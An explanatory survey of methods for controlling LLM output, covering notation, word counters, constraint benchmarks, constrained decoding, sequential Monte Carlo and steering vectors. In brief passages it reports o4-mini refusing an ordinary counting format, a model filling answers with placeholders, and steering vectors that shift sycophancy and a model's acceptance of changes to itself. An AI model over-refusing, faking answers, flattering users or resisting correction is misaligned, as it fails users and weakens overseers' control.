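A model may need an extra step when an instruction asks it to choose between options. In one test, the model received the first three sentences of a story, a gap for the fourth and two possible endings. Because a fourth sentence that suits one ending may not suit the other, FLAN-T5-xl wrote one for each ending, then compared the two completed stories and picked one. It chose the right ending 84.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentence and chose the ending in one step, and was right 88.7% of the time with REI and 89.0% with ordinary language. Zheng and colleagues give no result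 for FLAN-T5-xl without the extra step, so the step's benefit is unclear.

### REI against ordinary language

The main comparison gave GPT-3.5 the same tasks in ordinary language, also with eight examples. These are the shares of answers that met every requirement:

| Requirement | Ordinary language, first try | REI, first try | Ordinary language, after retries | REI, after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
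| Several words and a length | 17.9% | 60.4% | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| Position and length | 17.8% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 96.8% |
| Position, length and one word | 10.0% | 52.5% | 28.0% | 94.0% |
| Headline of a given length | 14.4% | 35.6% | 28.9% | 79.5% |
| Position and one word | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

REI did much better than ordinary language whenever the request included a length. When the only requirement was to include certain words, the final texts contained 98.6% of them with REI and 98.9% with ordinary language.

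The fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl did even better, meeting all the requirements at least 99.7% of the time on each of the five tasks. Its training hadn't included headlines or any request that combined a position with a required word.

The tags may have made GPT-3.5's sentences less natural. When the instructions specified several words and a length, its BLEU score against human-written answers was 19.5 with REI and 40.5 with ordinary language. When they specified position and length, REI didn't lower the score, and the results were 10.6 and 9.9 respectively.

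### What the word order and the retries explain

CommonGen normally lets the system choose the order of the words and their forms, such as "stand" or "stood". Zheng and colleagues supplied both from the human-written answer. Their ordinary-language prompts included the same information, so this doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of prompt. It does make comparisons with older systems unfair. FLAN-T5-xl included 100% of the required words, against 95.1% for NRP, the system with a second copy of the base model, but FLAN-T5-xl had an easier task. REI also can't express "in any order", so its users have to choose an order.

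The table shows that the ordinary-language baseline also had retries, but it may not have had as many as REI. A request that fails should use all eight tries. When requests specified several words and a length, 64% of the baseline's failed, so it should have averaged at least 5.5 tries, but Zheng and colleagues report 4.07. REI should have averaged at least 3.3 on the same task, but they report 2.23. Either some runs had a limit below eight, or the check that ended the retries differed from the one that produced the final scores.

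The first-try results avoid this problem, and REI is still well ahead in them. But its best final scores depend heavily on retries. For position and length, the first try succeeded 46.5% of the time, so later tries supplied more than half of the final 96.8%. The fine-tuned model relied less on retries. Its first-try success was at least 94.9% with headlines and with the two combinations of requirements from its training, but only 63.7% with a position and one word, a combination it hadn't seen.

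Retries also helped less than they would have if every try had the same independent 60.4% chance of success. Eight tries would then almost always have been enough, but REI reached only 67.4% on that task, so the same requests must have failed repeatedly.

### What the notation and the counters contribute

Zheng and colleagues didn't test REI without counters, or ordinary language with them, so their experiments can't fully separate the effect of the counters from that of the notation. The tasks that set no length give some indication, because their answers contain no word counters. When the task specified one word and its position, REI led by less than one point on the first try. In two translation tests that required certain German terms, it led by 4 and 7 points.

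The lead was larger, 86.1% to 67.1%, when the sentence had to contain several words in a fixed order. The notation may have made the order clearer, or the numbers attached to the words may have helped the model track its position in the sequence.

Adding a length requirement to that task lowered first-try success by 26 points with REI and by 49 points with ordinary language. The counters probably explain most of this difference, since they address length directly. Later work on counters without REI's tags supports this explanation.

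### Counters without the notation

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, added counters to prompts in ordinary language. In their method, CAPEL, the numbers run backwards and come before the words. A three-word answer might be

`<3>Soup <2>was <1>cold. <0>`

The model stops at zero, so it doesn't have to compare a running total with the target. The prompt contains detailed rules, a correct example and examples of typical errors. A program removes the markers afterwards.

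Xie and Lee first tested whether models could count by showing eleven of them short sentences and asking for the number of words. On average, the models were right at least 95% of the time for sentences of one or two words, but less than 20% of the time for sentences of ten. CAPEL therefore puts a marker before every word, since a marker before every fifth word would leave the model to count the words in between.

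When asked for texts of 1 to 1,000 words on no set topic, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% of the time with CAPEL. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 0.7% to 86.8%. CAPEL used no retries or training.

Length is harder to control when the answer also has to be useful. Xie and Lee used 175 requests based on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, and had another language model rate the answers. The results for GPT-4.1 show what the counters cost:

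| Method | Exact length | Average number of extra model calls | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| CAPEL | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then CAPEL, in one answer | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
| Retries with earlier attempts in view | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

Writing a number before every word seems to interfere with composing the answer, and drafting the answer without numbers first avoids most of that damage. Retries in ordinary language produced the best answers and nearly matched CAPEL's accuracy, but needed about nine times as many model calls.

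Counters can also increase the average error, even when they make more lengths exact. On the same requests, they raised Qwen3-8B's share of exact lengths from 2.3% to 40.6%, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. The reasoning model o4-mini sometimes refused to continue or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that it processed the countdown as a request to reveal its private reasoning. On targets of up to 1,000 words, CAPEL raised o4-mini's share of exact lengths from 41.6% to 51.2%, but its average error grew from 34 words to 347.

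With a plain request, the reasoning model reached 41.6%, compared with only 1.9% for GPT-4.1. A reasoning model can count in its hidden chain of thought, which may provide some of the benefit of counters without putting them in the answer.

### How well newer models follow hard constraints

Early benchmarks varied the wording of such requests. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to expand and rewrite 20 handwritten instructions for each kind of control, producing 1,000 instructions about length and 1,000 about keywords. The length instructions covered exact numbers, minimums, maximums, approximate lengths and ranges. The keyword instructions could require a word, forbid one or offer a choice between two, much like REI's choice tags.

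Most models can now easily include a required word, but counting is still harder for them. In *When Instructions Multiply*, a 2025 benchmark study, GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time. It produced the right number of bullet points 88% of the time and the right number of sentences 73% of the time.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, most of them in versions available in June 2026. Each model had to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, succeeded 62.7% of the time. The average was 49.5% over eleven models, excluding two Gemini models whose recorded answers stayed at about three words whatever the target.

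Small changes in wording had large effects. The study compared direct instructions with versions such as "Avoid using any number of words other than N":

| Requirement | Models | Direct wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of words | 11 | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| A keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 6 | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| Only data in the JSON format | 6 | 13.1% | 20.6% |

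The JSON result looks surprisingly low because the whole answer had to be valid JSON, so any introduction or formatting mark around the data counted as a failure. Two Claude models failed every time under every wording, probably more because they added such text than because they couldn't write JSON.

Models also follow some positive wordings less reliably than others. In a separate comparison of nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number at the end, succeeded 36.7% of the time. People have much less trouble with such variations. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet that wording lowered the models' success by 12.2 points.

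### Several constraints at once

A model that handles each constraint well can still fail when a request combines many of them. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of eight independent constraints, its chance of meeting all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured this effect in fifteen models, using 36 kinds of constraint and up to twelve per request. When given one constraint at a time, the models included the required words 98% of the time and produced a bullet list 99% of the time. With eight constraints, they met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight only 5.7% of the time. The success rate of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell below half at seven constraints. For twelve of the fifteen models, the success rate fell below half at three or fewer.

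Failures on different constraints were almost independent, except when the constraints depended on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence count. Vasileva therefore found no combination that would avoid the problem.

Asking the model to plan first didn't help either. Allowing five attempts raised success by 22 to 24 points at most, less than half of what independent attempts would have given. As with REI, some requests kept failing.

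### Training models on ordinary requests

FLAN-T5-xl's results came largely from training, and training also helps models follow constraints written in ordinary language. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 by rewarding it for passing a program's checks. On IFEval, whose 25 types of constraint were part of the training, its success rate rose from 68.6% to 89.3% for length, from 79.3% to 95.4% for keywords and from 94.2% to 99.2% for format.

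On IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, success with counting rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%, while success with rules about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Models trained on one range of numbers and tested on another scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well or better. *LARFT* (2026) concentrates on length, training models on 8,732 requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words.

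### Whether special notation still helps

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), proprietary models newer than the GPT-3 series always correctly identified whether a string matched a short regular expression. However, checking whether a string matches is easier than writing one that does.

In the closest recent test of notation, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models six requirements for each program, such as the language to use or a library to avoid. One version stated them in full sentences and another in short tags, such as `[L]TS [F]React` for "use TypeScript with the React framework". The models met 97.0% of the requirements with sentences and 97.2% with tags, and the plausible difference was at most about 2.5 points in either direction.

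Nearly all the failures involved requirements that went against the models' default behavior. In two tasks, the models used a forbidden or discouraged way of styling web pages in 81% and 90% of their attempts, and neither notation reliably prevented it. The tags made the requirements 71% shorter and the whole prompt about 25% shorter, though the saving on the whole prompt shrinks when the requirements are a small part of a long prompt.

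These results concern code, and most scores were too close to 100% to leave much room for improvement, so they don't prove that tags are useless for prose. But they agree with REI's results on tasks without a specified length, where the notation usually made little difference. Zhan and colleagues found sensitivity to wording, but their results support stating the requirement directly and putting the number early in the sentence, which is simpler than using a fixed notation.

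With a current model, it is therefore sensible to start with a short, direct request and have a program check the output. Counters are worth adding when the length must be exact and the model doesn't reason before it answers, preferably after the model has written an unconstrained draft. A formal pattern is still useful for the program's check, and a program can also use it to block tokens that would break the pattern as the model writes.

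## Enforcing a pattern during generation

*Constrained decoding* guarantees that the output matches a pattern by blocking every token that would break it. A prompt can't guarantee a match, even if it uses REI's notation. Constrained decoding requires a program that can change the model's logits.

### From a pattern to a mask

*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes an efficient version, released as the software library Outlines. It first turns the regular expression into a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the character it reads determine its next state. In some states, called accepting states, the text read so far is a complete match for the expression.

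Here is a slightly simplified version of their example, a pattern for numbers such as 42.1:

`[0-9]*\.?[0-9]*`

It stands for any number of digits, an optional decimal point and any number of further digits. The vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". Before generation starts, the program runs every token through the automaton from every state and records which ones fit:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Blocked tokens |
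|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| Digits only | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| Includes a decimal point | "42", "1" | "A", ".", ".2" |

Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes its logits.
2. The program looks up the current state and sets the logits of all blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token.
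4. It moves the automaton to the state that this token leads to.

Suppose the model starts by giving "A" a probability of 0.60, "42" 0.20, "1" 0.10, and "." and ".2" 0.05 each. Blocking "A" leaves a total of 0.40, so the others rise to 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the program draws ".2", the automaton moves to the last row of the table, and only digits can follow. The program lets the text end only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

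With the table, finding the allowed tokens takes about the same short time whatever the size of the vocabulary. Some earlier software tested every token in the vocabulary at every step (50,257 tokens for GPT-2), rereading the text from the beginning each time.

The guarantee covers only the form of the text. When Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 for Noam Chomsky's year of birth and enforced four digits beginning with 19, it wrote 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. A length limit can also stop generation before the pattern is complete.

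### Tokens and characters

The pattern describes characters, but the model generates tokens, and one token can span several parts of the pattern. For example, the token ".2" contains both a decimal point and a digit. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) handles this with a second automaton that translates tokens into characters.

Even with a correct mask, the model may split words into unusual tokens. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes a model that has to write "racecar". The model has no information about the pattern, so it may start with the token "r" and continue with "a", "ce" and "car". The spelling is right, but the model has probably seen few words split this way, and the text that follows may be worse. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches with the model's usual tokens can significantly lower accuracy, and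 proposes a method that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible.

### Why JSON needs a stack

In JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, a list can contain other lists to any depth. The text `[[[1]]]` needs three closing brackets because it has three opening ones. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of unlimited depth.

A *context-free grammar* can describe such formats because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a list contains values, and a value can be a list. Software checks the text with a *pushdown automaton*, which is a finite automaton with a stack. Each opening bracket puts an entry on the stack, and each closing bracket removes one.

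The stack complicates the table of allowed tokens. For example, the token "]]" is valid only if at least two lists are open. *XGrammar* (2024) therefore sorts tokens in advance by whether they are valid for every stack, for no stack, or only for some. Only the last group needs a check during generation.

### Valid text with the wrong probabilities

Masking considers whether a token *can* lead to a valid text but ignores how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the first token is either A or B:

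| First token | Base probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Correct probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. Masking treats the chance of a valid ending as 1 whenever one exists, so the program keeps choosing A and then forces continuations that are very unlikely under the model. Rejection sampling would produce the correct 9%, but would need about ten attempts for each valid text.

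*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) shows how masking can affect prose. One text broke off at "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and another contained "US infl- ation is back". The mask had apparently let the model begin words that it couldn't finish.

One remedy is to estimate the chance that the finished text will be valid. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to do this, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. They labelled every step of an output according to whether the finished text was valid, much as FUDGE's training does for soft attributes. The network takes as input the state of the grammar-checking software and the candidate token, and the program adds the logarithm of the network's estimate to the token's logit. On average, the best versions reduced the divergence from the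 correct distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of its level with masking, and they took at most 1.25 times as long.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo*, which develops many partial texts (*particles*) at once, needs no trained estimator. The version in Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeats three steps:

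1. **Extend.** The program adds a token to each particle, using the mask.
2. **Weight.** It multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking. It can also include the result of a slower check, such as running a piece of computer code.
3. **Resample.** When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Strong particles may be copied several times, while weak ones tend to disappear. The weights then become equal again.

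With 100 particles in the example, about 90 begin with A and 10 with B. Suppose the constraint takes effect at the next token, where the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.01 after A and 0.90 after B. The A particles have a combined weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the B particles have 10 × 0.90 = 9. Resampling leaves about 9 particles that begin with A and 91 that begin with B, which matches the proportions given by Bayes' rule.

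The method is less reliable with few particles. With eight, there is a 43% chance that all of them begin with A, in which case resampling can't produce a B. With 32, the chance is 3%, but the model has to extend four times as many texts.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on writing data-analysis code and database queries, designing molecules, and inferring goals. It let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size. It also needed 5 to 10 times fewer particles than methods that applied the constraints only to finished texts.

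### Grammar practice with small models

In October 2026, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues used the technique to make small models practise particular grammar with learners of English (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*). One target was "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing, as in "I enjoy cycling".

A short Python program represented each target. While the model wrote, the program looked for simple cues, such as the word "enjoy", and gave more weight to particles (candidate texts) that contained them. Once a text was complete, a grammatical parser checked the whole construction, so "enjoy something" would fail despite containing the cue. Every token came from the unmodified model's distribution, without a mask. The system returned the particle with the highest weight, and GPT-5-nano judged whether it contained the target.

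The first experiment used five targets in 25 conversation scenarios, with five runs of each. Given a detailed prompt, Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters produced the target 58% of the time with one particle, which is equivalent to ordinary generation, and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a Llama model 140 times larger. However, McCurdy and colleagues had changed the prompts slightly. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 78% in the earlier study but close to 100% with the new prompt alone, so the largest model might also have improved with the new prompt.

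Rejection sampling with the small Qwen model reached 82% with eight attempts and 91% with 32. Part of its deficit is probably due to scoring, since it got no credit for a text that failed the parser's check, even if GPT-5-nano would have accepted it. With a single attempt it scored only 36%, against 58% for the one-particle version, although both produce one ordinary text in that case.

McCurdy and colleagues also limited the vocabulary to about 3,400 word forms that advanced beginners know. With four particles, this reduced the small model's success rate from 95% to 85%, but using eight particles raised it to 94%.

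The second experiment compared the method with trained discriminators. In an earlier study, Dominik Glandorf and colleagues had trained a classifier for each of 29 grammar targets and used the classifiers in FUDGE, sometimes with a fine-tuned generator. McCurdy and colleagues repeated the same tasks, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a dialogue using up to six targets at once. The table gives the share of requested targets that appeared:

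| Method | One target | Three targets | Six targets | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 49.3% | 44.7% | 56.2% |
| FUDGE | 81.6% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| FUDGE and fine-tuning | 86.5% | 66.7% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 1 particle | 63.1% | 48.0% | 38.2% | 49.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 particles | 82.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
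| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 particles | 86.6% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 78.1% |

Sequential Monte Carlo needed no labelled examples, because GPT-5.4 wrote the checking programs. But McCurdy and colleagues rewrote the programs for eight targets by hand after poor initial results, which gave their method some advantage on this test. Sequential Monte Carlo also generated 8 or 32 texts (particles) for each one FUDGE generated, so its small lead with eight particles doesn't show that it uses computation more efficiently.

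Another language model rated the 32-particle texts higher than FUDGE's for grammatical correctness (4.50 versus 2.80 out of 5) but lower for relevance (4.02 versus 4.87) and richness of content (3.03 versus 4.27). Most of these differences were already present with one particle, so the steering probably didn't cause them. Texts that met several targets could still contain odd English (such as "I never thought he would get caught, didn't he?"), which is a serious flaw in material for learners.

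Human raters checked 99 texts from the two experiments, and the same trend appeared in their ratings. When there were six targets, the raters found 43% of them in texts made with two particles and 60% in texts made with 32.

A third experiment extended the method to 1,218 grammar targets, with GPT-5.4 again writing the checks. With 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 89% of the time at the lowest level of difficulty and 75% at the highest. GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, scored 95% and 96%. The technique is therefore most useful when the model has to be small, for example to run on a learner's own device. But with 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 60 words a minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that learners read, and memory use on the graphics processor rose from about 16 to 39 gigabytes.

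### Do enforced formats make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format such as JSON harms the content of an answer. Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the possible effects of asking for the format in the prompt from those of enforcing it with a mask.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models and three reasoning tests, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The request barely affected the accuracy of three newer commercial models. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced the XML data format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of working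 out the answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a suitable mask can't do harm. Suppose that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that the mask allows the correct answer. Blocking other tokens can then only raise the correct answer's probability:

P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

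Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step, so it is at most 1. In tests on open models with matched prompts, accuracy with masking was consistently equal to or higher than accuracy without it. The gains reached 17.4% when the mask also encoded facts about the task, such as that an answer must have exactly four letters.

This result is compatible with the distortion described earlier. If every valid text beginning with B is correct, the unconstrained model is right 9% of the time, the masked model 10% and rejection sampling 91%. Masking beats the unconstrained model because invalid answers count as wrong, but it is much less accurate than sampling from the correct conditional distribution. The proof also assumes that the mask doesn't change the reasoning, as it can when the model has to reason inside a JSON field.

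Other experiments found large losses from enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, while merely asking for JSON changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Its JSON was always valid, with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

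Ray's result is hard to explain by masking alone. If the mask had allowed everything in the model's original correct answers, it should not have changed them. The mask may have blocked harmless details, such as spacing or the order of the fields, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Software that enforces a format can therefore do harm even when the principle is sound.

The difficulty of the task matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used the prompt to request detailed JSON, without a mask. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers ran into the length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when the limit was long enough. On still harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only seven of 133 answers.

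Both sides have found that models do better when they reason freely before formatting the answer. In Fan's tests, reasoning freely first recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two.

It is also safer to write prose first and enforce the format afterwards, for example when a letter or an article has to fit a template. When Lee and colleagues asked models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format, quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. Reformatting a finished draft recovered much of the loss for most models, but letting the model reason before it wrote did not.

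## Steering vectors and how they are made from examples

A mask can enforce a format, but no pattern describes a warm tone or a positive review. To control soft attributes like these, a developer can use a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's activations while the model writes, to strengthen or weaken an attribute. PPLM also changes stored vectors inside the model, but it computes a new change for every token. A developer computes a steering vector only once, usually from a few dozen to a few hundred examples, and the base model stays frozen.

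### Attributes as directions

An activation in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, models represent features of a text, such as its sentiment, as directions in this space. The idea became popular through word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

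Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features linearly, from a weak one that covers only some features. The strong version is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the numbers they add in a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can say that it doesn't cover whichever feature is offered as a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to claim that a feature is represented linearly only for one feature at a time, in a particular model, layer and set of texts.

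How a feature is defined can affect how well a linear classifier reads it from a model's activations. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, then tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was right 62% to 75% of the time when it labelled pieces as black or white, and 99% of the time when it labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's.

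Even a perfect classifier shows only that the information is present in the activations. For steering to work, the later layers must also use it. The evidence that they do is reasonably good for sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a sentiment direction and removed the part of each activation that lay along it. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

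### The basic recipe

The simplest method has four steps:

1. The base model reads texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it.
2. At one chosen layer, the program averages the activations of each group.
3. It subtracts the second average from the first.
4. During generation, it adds the difference, multiplied by a steering strength α, to the activations at that layer.

With h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations of the two groups, the formulas are

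v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

h′ = h + αv

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for topic. Two positive reviews have the activations (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 2), and two negative ones have (−0.5, 2) and (0.5, 0). The means are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes the activation (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1). A strength of −0.5 changes it to (−0.5, 1) instead, which makes the text more negative.

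The topic stays the same because both groups cover the same topics on average. If the positive reviews were mostly about food and the negative ones mostly about films, the means might be (2, 2) and (0, 0). The vector would be (2, 2), and adding it would push every text towards both food and praise.

If this were the last layer, the effect on the next word would be easy to calculate. Suppose the output matrix has the column (1, 0) for "good" and (−1, 0) for "cold". Before steering, the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, so "good" is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as "cold". After steering, the logits are 1.5 and −1.5, so "good" is about 20 (e³) times as likely. DExperts, which adds the difference between two models' logits, has much the same effect. But developers usually add a steering vector near the middle of the model, and the remaining layers transform it in ways that no short formula describes.

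### Contrastive activation addition

An early method, Activation Addition, subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". One pair contains a lot of accidental detail. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, as in "We'd like to change you so you speak in more slang", followed by (A) for consent or (B) for refusal. The program takes both activations at the answer letter:

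v = (1 / N) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Averaging the differences between pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so this is still the basic method. The pairs guarantee that both groups contain the same questions, but they don't cancel the effect of the answer letters. If (A) always showed the behaviour, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B".

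Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours. These are some of the results for Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, as the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Instruction only | Instruction and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 45% | 57% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
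| Hallucination | 42% | 54% | 78% | 52% | 87% |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% | 95% | 92% |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% | 67% | 63% |

For the first two behaviours, combining the vector with an instruction had considerably more effect than the instruction alone. For sycophancy, the vector had little effect on the multiple-choice answers, and adding it even lowered the score slightly. The vectors also influenced free text. When asked about eating only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model called it "a great idea" with the sycophancy vector added and explained the need for a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

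### Principal components

*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. When applied to positive and negative examples together, it needs labels only to decide which end of the direction is positive. In the two-dimensional example, the four activations have a variance of 1.25 in the first number and 1 in the second, so the first principal component is the same sentiment direction as before.

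The agreement depends on the examples. If the second number ranged from −2 to 4 instead of 0 to 2, its variance would be 9, and the method would return the topic direction, though the difference of the means would still be (2, 0). One remedy is to apply the analysis to differences between pairs of activations, each scaled to the same length. If the pairs are chosen to differ mainly in the attribute, rather than at random, most of the remaining variation should lie along the attribute's direction.

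Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction. They measured how closely the directions agreed by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To test each direction's influence, they took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, swapped their activation values along that direction, left the rest of the activations unchanged, and counted how often the model's judgement flipped.

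| Method | Similarity to difference of means | Judgements flipped, template reviews | Judgements flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| First principal component | 0.95 | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Centres of two automatic clusters | 0.83 | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Direction trained to change the output | 0.87 | 100% | 53.5% |
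| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 0.6% |

The first four methods only describe where the examples lie, and each flipped less than a fifth of the judgements on real reviews. Training the direction for its effect on the model's output tripled that share. The similarities come from the first layer of GPT-2 Small and the flips from the best layer of a larger model, so the table can't show how much a given difference in angle matters.

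### Concept activation vectors

A *concept activation vector* comes from a classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, train a logistic regression to estimate from an activation h whether the model's output will have the attribute:

P(attribute | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector is v = w / ‖w‖, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. About 100 pairs of prompts and a few minutes of training are enough to compute it.

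The classifier also supplies a separate strength for each input. Suppose that the developer wants the estimated probability to be at least p. Moving h by ε along v raises w · h + b by ε‖w‖, so the smallest sufficient step is

ε = (ln[p / (1 − p)] − b − w · h) / ‖w‖

If the probability is already high enough, the program adds nothing. To remove an attribute, it uses the same formula with an upper limit, and ε is negative.

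In two dimensions, let w = (2, 0) and b = −2, which puts the boundary halfway between the two means. The activation (0.5, 1) gives w · h + b = −1, a probability of 27%. For a target of 73%, whose log-odds are 1, the step is (1 + 2 − 1) / 2 = 1. This moves the activation to (1.5, 1), as in the basic recipe. An activation of (1.2, 1) needs a step of only 0.3, but the basic recipe would still move it by 1.

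Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat continue the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive way. The model succeeded 55.7% of the time with their method, 52.8% with an instruction and 42.4% with Activation Addition. On highly toxic prompts, their method lowered the average toxicity score from 0.181 to 0.088, while Activation Addition lowered it to 0.162. The two methods use different vectors and set the strength differently, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results. The choice of training examples also mattered, since success on the reviews fell to 50.1% when the researchers skipped the step of keeping only prompts whose answers really had or lacked the attribute.

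The same method can steer topic and style. When asked to "introduce a building", the model described a children's museum when steered with a vector for "child" and a stadium when steered with one for "sports".

### Vectors trained for their effect

A developer can also train the vector directly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, describe the simplest version, which starts from example answers that have the attribute and adjusts w to make them more likely:

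loss = − Σ ln P(next token | text so far, with w added to every activation)

This is close to training a soft prompt. It takes more computation than averaging, but it needs no negative examples.

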